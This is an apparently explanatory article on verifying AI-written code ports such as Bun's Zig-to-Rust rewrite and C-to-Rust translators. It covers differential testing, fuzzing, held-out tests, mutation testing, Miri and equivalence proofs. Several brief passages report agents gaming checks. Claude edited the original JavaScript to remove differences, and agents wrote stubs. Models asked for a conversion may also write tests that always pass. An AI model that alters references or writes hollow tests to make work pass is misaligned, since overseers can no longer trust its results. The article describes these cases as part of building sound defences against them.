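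If Bun's team had withheld a random 400 of its 4,174 test files and the finished port had passed them all, the rule of three would put the share of failures among comparable unseen files below about 0.75%. Once agents have seen a hidden test to fix a failure, that test can't be used for this estimate again. In an open-source project, the model may also have seen the tests during training. Hidden tests cover only the cases their authors thought of, so they don't replace comparing the old and new code on newly generated inputs.

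### Why Bun's port got through

Sumner stopped the stubs by watching the agents for most of the 11 days and correcting their instructions. Nobody intervenes in SWE Refactor Bench, so an agent that starts with a wrong interpretation of the task can keep following it until its time runs out.

Bun's agents could also run the full test suite and fix failures until none were left. The benchmark's agents could run the original program and compare results, but they had to think of the inputs themselves. Because Bun's agents had used the suite to repair the port, a passing result was no longer independent evidence about inputs the suite doesn't cover.

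Sumner also spent far more. At list prices, Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of the old code. The best configuration in the benchmark cost about $75 per project, or less than 0.2 cents per line. Some of the benchmark's migrations leave most lines unchanged, so the gap per rewritten line is smaller, but still large.

Sumner's standard was also different from SWE Refactor Bench's. He merged the port once Bun's own tests passed on every platform, with more checking still to come before the release. The port would probably have failed SWE Refactor Bench, because the old Zig files were still there and the benchmark's six agents would have needed to find only one of the port's 19 known regressions.

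## Running the old and new versions on the same inputs

In SWE Refactor Bench, the agents that searched for faults ran the original program and the port on the same input and looked for a difference. Testers call this *differential testing*. The original program provides the expected results, but people or agents still have to choose the inputs, decide which differences matter and find the cause of each one.

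### Comparing two receipts

Suppose the online shop has moved its checkout to Rust. A tester takes an order for tea and a mug and runs it through both versions, giving each its own copy of the same database. (If they shared one, the first run would spend the customer's gift card and the second would fail.) Neither version may charge a real card or send a real email during the test. The old version produces the first receipt below, and the new version the second:

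```diff
-{"order": 81, "time": "09:14:02", "items": ["tea", "mug"], "subtotal": 50.00, "delivery": 0.00}
+{"order": 81, "time": "09:14:05", "items": ["mug", "tea"], "subtotal": 49.99, "delivery": 4.90}
```

The times differ because the runs were three seconds apart. The sequence of the items probably doesn't matter, unless the people who pack the parcel rely on it. The difference in the subtotal is a fault, and it has pushed the order below the 50-euro minimum for free delivery.

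Over thousands of orders, the harmless differences would make the faults hard to find, so the tester has to remove those differences first, usually with a rule that blanks out times and sorts lists before the comparison. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) attaches such rules to its tests as text patterns, for example to ignore file paths. But each rule also hides some possible faults. For example, if the tester sorts the lists, a port that scrambles the order of the items will pass.

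Giving both versions the same fixed clock and random seed is safer because it prevents differences caused by time or randomness. Running the old version twice is an easy way to find fields that vary on their own. Li and colleagues left out concurrent programs, whose output can vary with timing.

Printing a receipt is also only part of what a checkout does. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, runs a programme called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that compare printed text, error messages and the return code, a number that signals success or failure. For libraries, the tests compare the data that a call returns. A fuller format adds every file that the program created, changed or deleted, so a checkout that printed the correct receipt but never saved the order would fail.

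Even a complete recording is useless if the *harness*, the code that runs both versions and compares them, runs the wrong code. One TRACTOR team wrote a function in safe Rust and added a wrapper so that C programs could call it. The wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function, so tests run through the wrapper could not find faults in the safe code.

### How much difference to allow

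Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so the order of a calculation can change its last digits. In most languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A port that adds the same numbers in a different order can be correct without matching the original's output exactly.

This happens constantly in scientific programs, which split their sums across many processors. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, test translations from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips, to OpenMP, which works on other hardware too. If a program comes with its own check of the results, they use that. Otherwise they choose one of three measures of the distance between the old outputs x and the new outputs y, and set a limit on it:

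- the sum of the differences, Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|
- the square root of the summed squares, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²
- the largest single difference, max|xᵢ − yᵢ|

Whether a test limits the sum of the differences or the largest single difference can decide whether it catches a fault. Suppose a simulation produces a million numbers, each off by a harmless 0.000001 except for one that is off by 0.5. The harmless differences add up to about 1, so the limit on the sum has to be higher than that. If the tester sets it at 2, the faulty output passes with a sum of about 1.5. The largest single difference is 0.5, 500,000 times the harmless level, so almost any sensible limit on the largest difference would expose the fault.

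Amounts of money should match exactly. With a tolerance of one cent, the subtotals on the two receipts would count as matching, even though the one-cent difference costs the customer 4.90 euros.

### Which inputs to try

Recorded traffic is the most realistic source of inputs. The shop can save last month's orders and replay them, including odd ones that no tester would invent. (A team can also compare the versions on live traffic during the release.) But common cases dominate any recording. If one order in 50,000 combines a gift card with a refund, a recording of 20,000 orders has only a 33% chance of containing one.

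Edge values fill some of the gaps. For the delivery rule, they are 49.99, 50.00 and 50.01 euros, an empty basket, and the largest order the shop accepts. A program called a *fuzzer* can generate thousands more inputs. A *grammar-based* generator follows the rules of the format, so it can produce valid orders with unusual contents. Purely random characters are of little use for testing a program that reads structured text, because it rejects nearly all of them immediately.

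In one of Kaizen's examples, generated inputs revealed a translation error that the developers' own inputs had missed. The program simulates nerve cells, which can't fire again immediately after firing, and the translation left out the single statement that counts down the resting time. On three inputs supplied by the program's developers, both versions gave identical results. Two inputs from Kaizen's generator, one with 1,280 cells for one time step and one with 409,600 cells for 200 steps, both exposed the error. The models that made these translations were small and old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the developers' three inputs would not have exposed the same omission by any model.

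Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, automated the whole procedure, partly with code from the car-parts maker Bosch. Their system reads the parameters, return type and global variables of a C function and writes a harness for it. The harness turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments, calls the C and Rust versions, and compares the results until a time limit. The system sends any difference back to the model, which tries again. A crash in the Rust version counts against the translation only if the C version doesn't crash too. If no difference appears within the time limit, the system counts the translation as a success, though Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the versions are equivalent. Their files averaged 40 lines, and a fuzzer could explore far less of a whole program in the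 same time.

Tests that run every line of the old code can still miss inputs on which the new code behaves differently. Li and colleagues compared two versions of a system for translating C to Rust on 57 small Unix tools. In one version, an agent searched for inputs on which the C and the Rust disagreed, and a second agent repaired the Rust. In the other, the first agent only wrote tests that ran more lines. They then ran each version's translations on the tests from the other version. The translations from the search for disagreements passed 95.1%, and the others passed 58.4%. Both versions had compared the C and the Rust on every test, so the gap is probably because tests written to reach new lines seldom hit the inputs where the programs differ. The search cost about $29 per tool.

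### When the old program is no guide

C does not define the result of some operations, such as reading past the end of an array. A compiler may handle them in any way, so the old program's output can change with a compiler setting, and the port has no fixed output to match.

Okhravi and colleagues treat whatever the compiled C program does on their test machine as correct, but their automatic scoring skips the tests that they know trigger undefined behaviour. They consider it worst if a port silently does something different, but leave open whether it should reproduce the old result or stop with an error. For a company, the answer depends on why it is porting the code. Customers may rely on the old result, but a team that moves to Rust to get rid of memory errors is unlikely to want to reproduce them. Either way, a person should see these cases listed separately.

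The old program is sometimes wrong. In three of Kaizen's 16 applications, the developers' CUDA version failed on generated inputs that the translation passed. Kling put compatibility first in Ladybird's port and correctness "a close second". That order is sensible because a port that also corrects old bugs produces different output on every affected input, and a new fault in the same place is easy to overlook among the expected differences. It is usually better to reproduce the bug, write it down and fix it after the switch.

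An agent can also make the two versions agree by changing the old one. The programmer vjeux had Claude port a game simulator from JavaScript to Rust and found that it sometimes edited the original JavaScript to resolve a difference. Li and colleagues prevent this by making the C source read-only for their agents.

### Finding where the two versions part

A difference in the final output may come from any of thousands of earlier steps. If the tester can see intermediate results, only the first mismatch matters, because it may have caused all the later ones. On the shop's receipts, for example, the delivery charge is wrong only because the subtotal is wrong.

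The Pokémon battle simulator that vjeux ported has about 100,000 lines in its Rust version. Both versions received the same teams, moves and random seed, which fixes every random event in a battle. Claude wrote a script that printed the random numbers drawn and the actions taken at each turn, so every investigation could start at the turn where the versions first differed. Over three weeks, Claude fixed about one fault every 20 minutes. Vjeux started with 100 battles and moved on to 1,000, 10,000 and more, and the larger batches revealed rarer faults. At the time of writing, 80 of the first 2.4 million battles, or one in 30,000, still had different results in the two versions.

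Intermediate results also help with programs that have no tests. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes how the French AI company moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program simulates an underground reservoir and had no test suite or central documentation. Before translating anything, Mistral added code to the Fortran that saves its state at chosen points, some of which the client's engineers had marked as critical. A test then loads the saved state into the new C++ module and compares its results with the Fortran's. In one example, the Fortran computes a gas density of 42.71834, and the C++ must produce the same value.

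On the first attempt, agents worked alone for a week and produced C++ code that functioned but looked like Fortran. Mistral started again with more structure and eventually put a person in charge of each module's workflow.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) gives an example of what repairs cost when nobody compares the old and new versions during translation. It reports that Intel's tool translated 112,000 lines of C from a command-line version of Git into Rust without using its tests. The Rust compiled and `git help` worked, but `git blame` crashed immediately, partly because one line compared the memory addresses of two objects instead of their contents. With an agent's help, a developer got the official benchmark script running in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model fees. The known failure was cheap to repair, but the repair doesn't show that the rest of the program was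 correct.

### Eleven translators, tested again

Researchers have built dozens of systems that translate C to Rust with language models, and each system's reported success rate is based on its own check. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 of these systems and examines their checks. For the 11 systems that had released both the original C and their Rust translations in a form others could run, Hassnain ran both versions on newly generated inputs and compared every output.

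All eleven had released faulty translations. Hassnain counted each cause once, however many inputs it affected, and found 160 defects in 126 translations, about one in eight of those tested. Ninety-three were outright errors on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In another 12, the Rust matched a bug fix or a recorded answer instead of the C, and one involved shifting the bits of a negative number.

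The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, 56 of which contained an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that would expose the fault.

| System | Translations tested | Faulty | Faulty but accepted | How the check went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | it never compared the programs on an exposing input |
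| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | it rejected all six, but the release included them as successes |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | its tests lacked unusual inputs, such as a number with a space in front |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | it never tried n = 1, where the program crashes |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | it repaired the output before comparing |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | four faults needed inputs it didn't run, and one test reported success despite failing |
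| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | for one library, its tests never called a faulty function |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | it ran 47 inputs, against 8,574 in the re-test |

The other three systems, Syzygy, PtrTrans and RustAssure, had one faulty translation each and no recorded verdict on it.

Some checks triggered a bug but missed it because they didn't examine the program's output directly. RustMap's version of the compressor bzip2 adds 5,000 zero bytes to the start of every file it compresses, so the ordinary bzip2 program can't read the file. RustMap's check first passed the file through a recovery tool, which removed the zeros. C2SaferRust's version of `head`, a program that prints the beginning of a file, lost 4,095 bytes of a test file. The test sent the output to a device that always reports a full disk, so the missing bytes didn't affect the result.

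To avoid blaming the Rust for undefined behaviour in the C, Hassnain counted a difference only if the C ran on that input, under two compilers, without warnings from tools that detect memory errors and undefined operations. The C also had to give the same result at three optimisation levels and whether characters were treated as signed or unsigned numbers. These rules and some smaller exclusions removed 20 of 180 candidate defects. An AI model sorted the differences into defects, and Hassnain compared its labels with a person's on only 12 cases. The model and the person disagreed about whether to count two of them. But Hassnain also traced every counted defect to a cause in the Rust source.

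Most of these translations are single functions or small programs, so the rate of one in eight doesn't apply to a port like Bun's. The 23 systems that Hassnain couldn't re-test may be better or worse. The weaknesses of the checks generalise more easily, since a larger program has more inputs that a check can miss.

### A function that agrees at 0 and 1

One of the faulty functions from VERT computes hexagonal numbers, which count the dots in a pattern of nested hexagons (1, 6, 15, 28 and so on). The C uses the formula n(2n − 1). The Rust has a loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

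```rust
fn hexagonal(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut sum = 0;
    for i in 1..=n {
        sum += 2 * i - 1;
    }
    sum
}
```

For n = 3, the C returns 3 × 5 = 15, while the loop adds 1 + 3 + 5 and returns 9. The loop always adds up the first n odd numbers, and their sum is n². The two versions therefore agree only where

n(2n − 1) = n², which simplifies to n² = n

and so only at n = 0 and n = 1. A single test with n = 1 runs every line of both functions and finds nothing wrong, which shows how little line coverage can mean. Any larger number would have exposed the fault until the results became too big to store.

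VERT recorded this function as passing two checks. One was a fuzzer, but the released command only replays saved inputs, and just 2 of 506 programs came with any. The other was a *model checker*, a tool that examines all inputs within a set range. It ran the Rust at n = 12, allowed only 0 and 1 for the copy of the C, and never reached the instruction that compares the results. Comparing both functions at 0 and 1 would still have shown no difference, because those are the two values where they agree.

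### A million clean runs and an empty file

*Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a far more thorough check. The system translated Zopfli, a compression program of about 3,000 lines, from C to Rust using 26 test inputs. The researchers then ran both versions on a million inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters, which together covered 95% of the lines in the original. Some inputs crashed the Rust version. To find the cause, they compared each function's results with values recorded from the C version and looked for the innermost function whose results differed. After a small repair, all million inputs passed.

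Hassnain then gave both an empty file. The C version still writes a short closing block, which the compressed format requires, but the Rust version writes nothing.

By the rule of three, a million clean runs put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, which never included inputs shorter than ten characters. If one in 10,000 of the files customers compress is empty, the port fails on at least 100 files in a million, over 30 times the bound. Ten million more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal these failures.

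Allowing a length of zero would hardly have helped. If the generator were equally likely to pick any length from 0 to 10 million, a million draws would have only about a 10% chance of including an empty file. A tester who adds an empty file by hand finds the fault in one run.

The clean result has two other limitations. The researchers compared how much the two versions compressed each input, but two files of the same size can have different contents, and one could be corrupt. They had also repaired the program after failures on these same inputs, so strictly speaking, the bound requires a new set of inputs that weren't used for repairs.

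### Inputs that the agents have not seen

The problem is worse if agents repair a port against the same inputs for days, so a team also needs *held-out* inputs, which the agents never see. In Hassnain's survey, 25 systems run inputs in their repair loop, and only six of those report results on inputs that the loop never used.

In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language), each with 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C. Every port passed all the tests the agents could use, and these tests ran 74% to 88% of the lines in the original programs. But on separate tests that the agents never saw, the ports passed only 62% to 92%.

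Searching for inputs on which the old and new versions disagree narrows the gap. On six small programs, Li and colleagues' system raised the pass rate on hidden tests from 89.2% to 98.2% in ten rounds. A stronger model working without the search reached 94.7%. In a migration, the team can easily generate a fresh batch of held-out inputs for each release candidate.

### Testing the comparison itself

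If a comparison finds no differences, either the port is good or the comparison is missing bugs. *Mutation testing* helps to tell which by planting bugs on purpose, as a team can also do to measure its AI reviewers. The tester takes a copy of the port that agrees with the original, changes one small detail and runs the comparison again. In the shop's delivery rule, the bug could be `>` in place of `>=`, which only an order of exactly 50 euros exposes. The tester repeats this with many changes, one at a time, and the share that the comparison catches measures how well it finds bugs. Anthropic recommends at least a basic version of this before every migration.

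Of the 34 systems in the survey, only one had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. Hassnain did this for the re-test's own comparisons, by swapping arithmetic and comparison operators and changing constants by one. The results range widely:

| Translations from | Share of planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| PtrTrans | 91% |
| FLOURINE (functions on plain numbers) | 88% |
| AdaTrans | at least 75% |
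| His2Trans | 53% |
| ACTOR | at least 42% |
| C2SaferRust | 20% |

So the 160 defects are a minimum. For C2SaferRust, the re-test found nine defects using a comparison that caught a fifth of the planted bugs. That would suggest about 45 defects in all, if models' mistakes were as easy to catch as planted bugs such as swapped operators.

Planted bugs that escape can reveal missing inputs. In the C2SaferRust programs, 935 bugs escaped that Hassnain couldn't show to be harmless, and 619 of them were in code that none of the inputs had run. Even a perfect comparison won't catch 100% of planted bugs, because some changes have no effect on behaviour.

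Planted bugs matter most when agents write the tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, write equivalence tests for 68 C libraries. The tests reached 88% of the code's branches on average and cost about $13 per library. They worked as well as expert-written tests when used as feedback during translation. But Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model asked for both a conversion and its tests may write tests that always pass. Such tests can reach every branch while checking nothing, and only a planted bug will reveal the problem.

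### Matching byte for byte

Kling avoided any argument about tolerances by requiring the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's exactly. Ladybird's 25,000 lines of Rust turn JavaScript into a tree and then into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions. Both the tree and the bytecode matched in 52,898 tests from the JavaScript standard's own suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running, comparing their output for every script on every page. By the end of February, the Rust version was on by default on all platforms, according to Ladybird (2026).

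The strict rule catches a fault in the bytecode even if the web page looks right. But it also forces the Rust version to reproduce details that no user cares about, such as how the C++ version assigns temporary storage to values. The rule only suits code whose output is fully determined by its input, which is true of a compiler but not of a program that waits for several servers at once.

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can check their work without choosing any inputs. They have only the finished program, the *binary*, and write source code that should produce it. They compile each function with the compiler that the game's developers used and compare the result with the original bytes. If the whole binary matches, the rebuilt game behaves exactly like the original on every input. Agents can run this check after every attempt, but a match doesn't make the code readable,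 since the binary usually lacks the original names and comments. This test doesn't work for a port to another language, because a different compiler produces different bytes even from code that behaves the same.

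## What compilers, memory checkers and proofs can guarantee

Comparing outputs tests only the inputs that somebody runs. A compiler checks narrower properties, but it checks them in every line of the port, including lines that no test reaches. The simplest check concerns *types*, the kinds of data a program handles. If a function requires a number and another part of the port passes it text, the build fails.

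### What Rust's compiler rules out

Rust's compiler also checks ownership. Like the `Box` that held Bun's pipe, every value has one owner at a time. Code can hand a value to a new owner or lend it out for a while, but it can't use the value once the memory is free:

```rust
let receipt = String::from("tea, mug");
drop(receipt);             // frees the memory
println!("{}", receipt);   // the compiler rejects this line
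```

An equivalent program in C or Zig can compile, but its last line would read memory that may already hold something else, a fault called *use after free*. Freeing the same memory twice, a *double free*, also fails to compile in safe Rust, because `receipt` owns nothing after the first free. The forum thread *TWiR quote of the week* quotes Bun's plan for the rewrite, which estimated that 75 of 108 bugs would not have compiled in a language with such rules. Some of the others, such as races with the garbage collector that cleans up JavaScript's memory, can occur in any language.

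The compiler doesn't check whether a program does what it is meant to do, so it accepts a wrong formula. The loop that miscalculated the hexagonal numbers breaks none of Rust's rules, and neither does the address comparison that broke `git blame` in Intel's translation of Git. Arvinte and Cornelius had started every file with a setting that makes the compiler reject any code whose memory safety it can't check, and all 116,000 lines of Rust passed.

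### Code that the compiler takes on trust

The Rust compiler can't check some operations, such as following a bare memory address or calling a library written in C. It allows them only in code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer has to make sure they are safe. According to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, 24,362 of about 127,000 Rust packages use the keyword, mostly to call code in other languages.

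In July 2026 Bun's code had about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords. By Sumner's count, the `unsafe` blocks held about 27,000 of some 780,000 lines, and 78% of the blocks were a single line, such as one call into a C library. But a mistake in one unsafe line can cause a memory fault in safe code far away.

A Bun user found an example on 15 May, the day after the merge, and opened a GitHub issue complaining that the codebase "fails even the most basic miri checks". Miri runs a Rust program step by step and reports undefined behaviour, such as reading freed memory. The issue concerned the function `PathString::init`, which stored a reference to some text. An `unsafe` line in it declared that the text would stay in memory for as long as the program ran, which wasn't true. A caller could therefore free the text and then read it without writing `unsafe` anywhere, and the compiler would accept the code.

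About 70 places called the function, and giving the compiler the text's true lifetime would have meant reworking all of them. The team instead marked the whole function as unsafe and documented the condition that callers must meet. The compiler still doesn't check that condition, but it forces every caller to use an unsafe block, which a reader can find. This repair makes the code easier to check even though it adds unsafe blocks, so the number of blocks is a poor measure of risk.

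Sumner points out that the Zig version "had no greppable unsafe keyword", so nobody could search for the risky code. This is a good reply to the objection that 13,000 unsafe keywords make the port worse than the original, because any line of the Zig could have contained a memory fault. It doesn't address the complaint in the issue, which was that code labelled safe was not actually safe.

The team responded quickly to that complaint. *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), a log of changes from 17 May, records a new command that runs Miri on selected pure-Rust crates. The same change fixed a serious aliasing fault, in which code breaks Rust's rules about references to the same memory. By July, CI was running Miri on a growing part of the code. The team also runs a fuzzer continuously on Bun's parsers, and its first 100 billion runs led to about 15 pull requests.

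Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, sorted 13,365 unsafe blocks by what it would take to remove them. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. Its first step is to repair the functions that are wrongly labelled safe, which doesn't lower the number of unsafe blocks. Seven weeks later, Sumner's total was still about 13,000.

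Miri checks only the runs it performs, so like any test it depends on somebody choosing the right inputs. According to Rust's documentation for Miri, it can't establish *soundness*, the guarantee that safe code can never trigger undefined behaviour by calling the code in question. It also doesn't support networking or most other system functions, so it can't check much of Bun, which developers use to run web servers.

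Even a port with no unsafe blocks depends on unsafe code written by other people, because much of Rust's standard library has unsafe code beneath its safe functions. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft lab found bugs in the library that a program written entirely in safe Rust can trigger.

### Proving that two versions agree

To rule out wrong formulas too, a tool has to compare the port with the old program on every input. For simple code it can do this with algebra. Let t be the order total in the online shop. The old version waives the delivery charge if t ≥ 50, and a faulty port does so if t > 50. A *solver*, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions, can search for a t that satisfies one rule but not the other. It returns t = 50, which a tester might not have tried. If the port is correct, the solver reports that no such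 t exists, which proves that both versions waive the charge for the same orders.

Tools obtain these formulas by *symbolic execution*, which means running a program with symbols in place of its inputs. Loops complicate this because the number of steps depends on the input. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, use the example of a function that checks whether a list contains the same number twice. Both versions copy the list and sort it, so that equal numbers end up next to each other. In simplified form, the C then runs this loop:

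```c
for (size_t i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (sorted[i] == sorted[i - 1]) return true;
return false;
```

The Rust does the same in one line:

```rust
sorted.windows(2).any(|pair| pair[0] == pair[1])
```

VERT's model checker uses *bounded model checking*, which would examine every list up to a set length, such as ten numbers. This covers far more lists than any test could run, but leaves longer ones unchecked. A port that stored its position in the list in a single byte could fail on lists of 256 or more numbers and still pass the check.

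A proof by induction has no such limit. It starts from the claim that, before each comparison, both versions have the same sorted list, are at the same position in it and have found no duplicate.

1. The claim is true before the first comparison.
2. If it is true before any comparison, both versions compare the same two numbers. Either both return true, or both move on and the claim is true again.
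3. If they reach the end of the list, both return false.

The two versions therefore agree on lists of every length. In Kim, Ryu and Hong's tool, R2C2, AI agents write such proofs and a *proof assistant* called Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents.

This approach, called *translation validation*, proves each translation correct separately. The alternative is to prove once that the translator never makes a mistake, which isn't possible for a language model because the model follows no fixed procedure that anyone could verify.

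R2C2 works on LLVM IR, an intermediate form that both the C and the Rust compiler produce, because no formal definition describes the two languages in the same terms. It proves that the Rust *refines* the C, meaning that anything the Rust can do is something the C could also have done:

behaviours(Rust) ⊆ behaviours(C)

If the C code has undefined behaviour on some input, any result counts as something it could have done, so the proof doesn't restrict what the Rust code does with that input.

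### The largest programs proved so far

R2C2's benchmark has 519 C programs, averaging 13.3 lines, with a maximum of 154. The tool proved 486 of the translations correct, found three incorrect, and was inconclusive on the other 30. A separate case study applied the tool to a small image compression library that reads and writes files.

Each translation took about 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, or about 22 cents per line of C. That rate probably wouldn't hold for all of Bun's Zig, because a proof about one function relies on facts about every function it calls, and Bun's port is about 5,000 times as long as the longest program in the benchmark. If it did hold, the proofs would cost about $117,000, less than the port itself. R2C2 also needs a description of each library function a program uses, and so far has 25 for C and 49 for Rust.

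In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) translated 115 eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel. The programs came from software in real use, including Katran, which distributes Meta's network traffic. Symbolic execution and a solver proved 109 of the translations equivalent to the originals. Three more were proved equivalent for only some entry points, and another three were too large for the symbolic execution to finish. The method suits eBPF programs unusually well because Linux accepts only those it can show will stop.

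Some proofs failed because the old program was wrong. Katran's C code used `=`, which changes a value, where it needed `==`, which compares two. Dasu and colleagues found nine such bugs, two of which revealed secret kernel addresses to ordinary programs. A faithful port would have kept them all. When the two versions differ, a language model judges which one is wrong. If it picks the C version, the tool stops translating and reports the bug. The resulting guarantee covers only runs that don't trigger the faults the tool is meant to remove.

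*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents moved a far larger program, along with its proofs, from the proof assistant Rocq to another one, Lean, in six weeks. The program, CompCert, is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the C it started from. The original has 149,038 lines, and the agents completed all 4,908 required proofs. This gives a different guarantee, because Lean confirmed that the new compiler satisfies the new theorems but not that those theorems mean the same as the old ones. Lean would accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

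All of these guarantees rest on assumptions. R2C2's proof holds only if the compilers are correct and the tool's descriptions of LLVM IR and the library functions are accurate. The port must use only safe Rust, and the program can have only one public function. If the user restricts the inputs, for example to positive numbers, the proof applies only to those inputs. Heimdall's guarantee depends on its own symbolic execution and equivalence checker being correct. Its makers are the ones in Hassnain's survey who tested their check on translations known to be wrong.

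### Proofs that prove nothing

A checker can report success without having compared anything. Suppose that a tester wants to prove the shop's delivery rule for large and small orders and writes both conditions into one check:

```rust
assume(total > 50);
assume(total < 50);
assert!(old_delivery(total) == new_delivery(total));
```

The checker checks only totals that meet both assumptions. No number meets both, so it never reaches the assertion, finds no violation and reports that the two versions agree. It would report the same if `new_delivery` returned a random number. This kind of error has occurred with real tools. Hassnain found 21 wrong translations that had passed a model checker whose assertion was unreachable.

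A milder version of this problem is harder to notice. If a user restricts the proof to positive inputs but the shop records refunds as negative numbers, the proof is valid but doesn't cover refunds. Undefined behaviour can have the same effect. If the old C code reads past the end of an array on every input, any port counts as a refinement of it, so a proof of refinement guarantees nothing about how the port behaves.

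A reviewer can check whether an assertion is reachable by replacing it with one that is certainly false, such as `assert!(1 == 2)`. If the checker still reports success, it never reached the assertion. Planting a bug in the port is a stronger test, because it also shows whether the comparison covers the right outputs.

### Which code a person still has to read

A reviewer looking for memory faults can start with the unsafe blocks. At 400 lines an hour, reading the 27,000 lines in Bun's unsafe blocks would take about 68 hours, or 17 days at four hours a day. Reading all 780,000 lines would take 1,950 hours. The setting that Intel used can shorten the search, since a crate that compiles with it contains no unsafe code of its own.

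A reviewer has to read the code around the unsafe blocks too, because the flaw in `PathString::init` was in what it allowed its callers to do. For every safe function that contains an unsafe line, the reviewer has to check whether any caller could misuse it. In Sumner's shortened version of the code that closes pipes, the faulty call is outside any unsafe block. For the many single-line calls into C, the reviewer also needs the C library's documentation.

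Other languages also let programmers bypass the compiler's checks. TypeScript does not check any value that the programmer labels `any`, so someone reviewing a port to TypeScript could begin by searching for that word.

Only a proof of equivalence reduces the reading needed to find wrong formulas. For now, such proofs are realistic only for small, self-contained functions, such as one that calculates a delivery charge or a checksum. For those, a person can read the theorem and its assumptions instead of comparing the two versions line by line. R2C2 can't handle code that manages several network connections at once, and Miri can't run it, so that code should be among the first that people read.

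## Releasing the new version in stages

Some faults will get past every check described so far, and users will be the first to encounter them. The team can limit how many users are affected by moving only some of them to the new version at first. Suppose the online shop takes 20,000 orders a day. If it moves every customer to the Rust checkout at once, a faulty delivery charge can spoil up to 20,000 orders on the first day, compared with about 200 if it moves one customer in a hundred.

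Teams usually go through these stages in order, though few go through all of them:

| Stage | Who depends on the new version | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | the team and its colleagues | crashes, missing features, slow pages |
| Shadow run | nobody | wrong answers to real requests, lack of capacity |
| Canary release | a small share of customers | faults in saving data, taking payments and sending messages |
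| Gradual widening | more customers each week | rarer faults, problems under heavy load |
| Removal of the old code | everybody, with no quick way back | anything that still needed the old code |

Bugs found during internal use do little harm, because colleagues report them quickly and the shop loses no sales. But a few dozen employees won't try everything that customers do. They also need to run the same build that customers will get. One of Bun's regressions appeared only in release builds, not in the debug builds that developers use.

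### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, the old checkout keeps serving every customer. The new checkout receives a copy of each order, and a program compares the two results and discards the new one. This resembles the comparison before release, except that the inputs are live orders, arriving at the pace the new version will have to handle. GitHub's open-source library Scientist, from 2016, does the same for a single function. It runs both the old and new code, always returns the old code's result, and records any difference in the result or the running time.

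The new checkout still must not charge cards or send emails, and it still needs its own copy of the database for anything beyond reading data. One wrong entry in that copy can cause hundreds of differences the next day, so the team has to refresh it regularly. Customers also run some risk, because the copied orders contain their addresses, which the new version could leak.

A shadow run needs surprisingly few requests to reveal a fault. Suppose the port fails on 2 in every 10,000 orders that the old version handles correctly. Each failure shows up as a difference from the old version's answer, and by the rule of three, a run of 15,000 orders has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Somebody still has to distinguish that failure from the harmless differences.

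In 2026, Anthropic used its live system to check a new Rust version of its Messages API, the service through which customers' programs and the company's own apps reach Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that such a port is easier to write than to verify, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers. Claude wrote a first Rust version of the core in about a week, and teams of agents then found and fixed differences between it and the Python version. Getting the code ready for customers took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026).

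### How many requests a canary needs

In a canary release, the team sends a small share of customers to the new version, and those customers receive its answers. The team compares the error rate for these customers with the rate for customers on the old version. Only one version now answers each request, so the team can't compare two answers to the same request, and chance affects both error counts.

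Suppose that 0.10% of requests fail in the old version and 0.12% in the new one. The team wants at most a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the 5% level), and an 80% chance of noticing this rise if it is real (80% power). The number of requests it needs in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With p₁ = 0.0010 and p₂ = 0.0012, n comes to about 431,000. In groups of that size, the team would expect 431 errors from the old version and 517 from the new one, a gap of 86. Chance alone typically moves the gap by about 31 in either direction, so with much smaller groups the rise would disappear in the noise.

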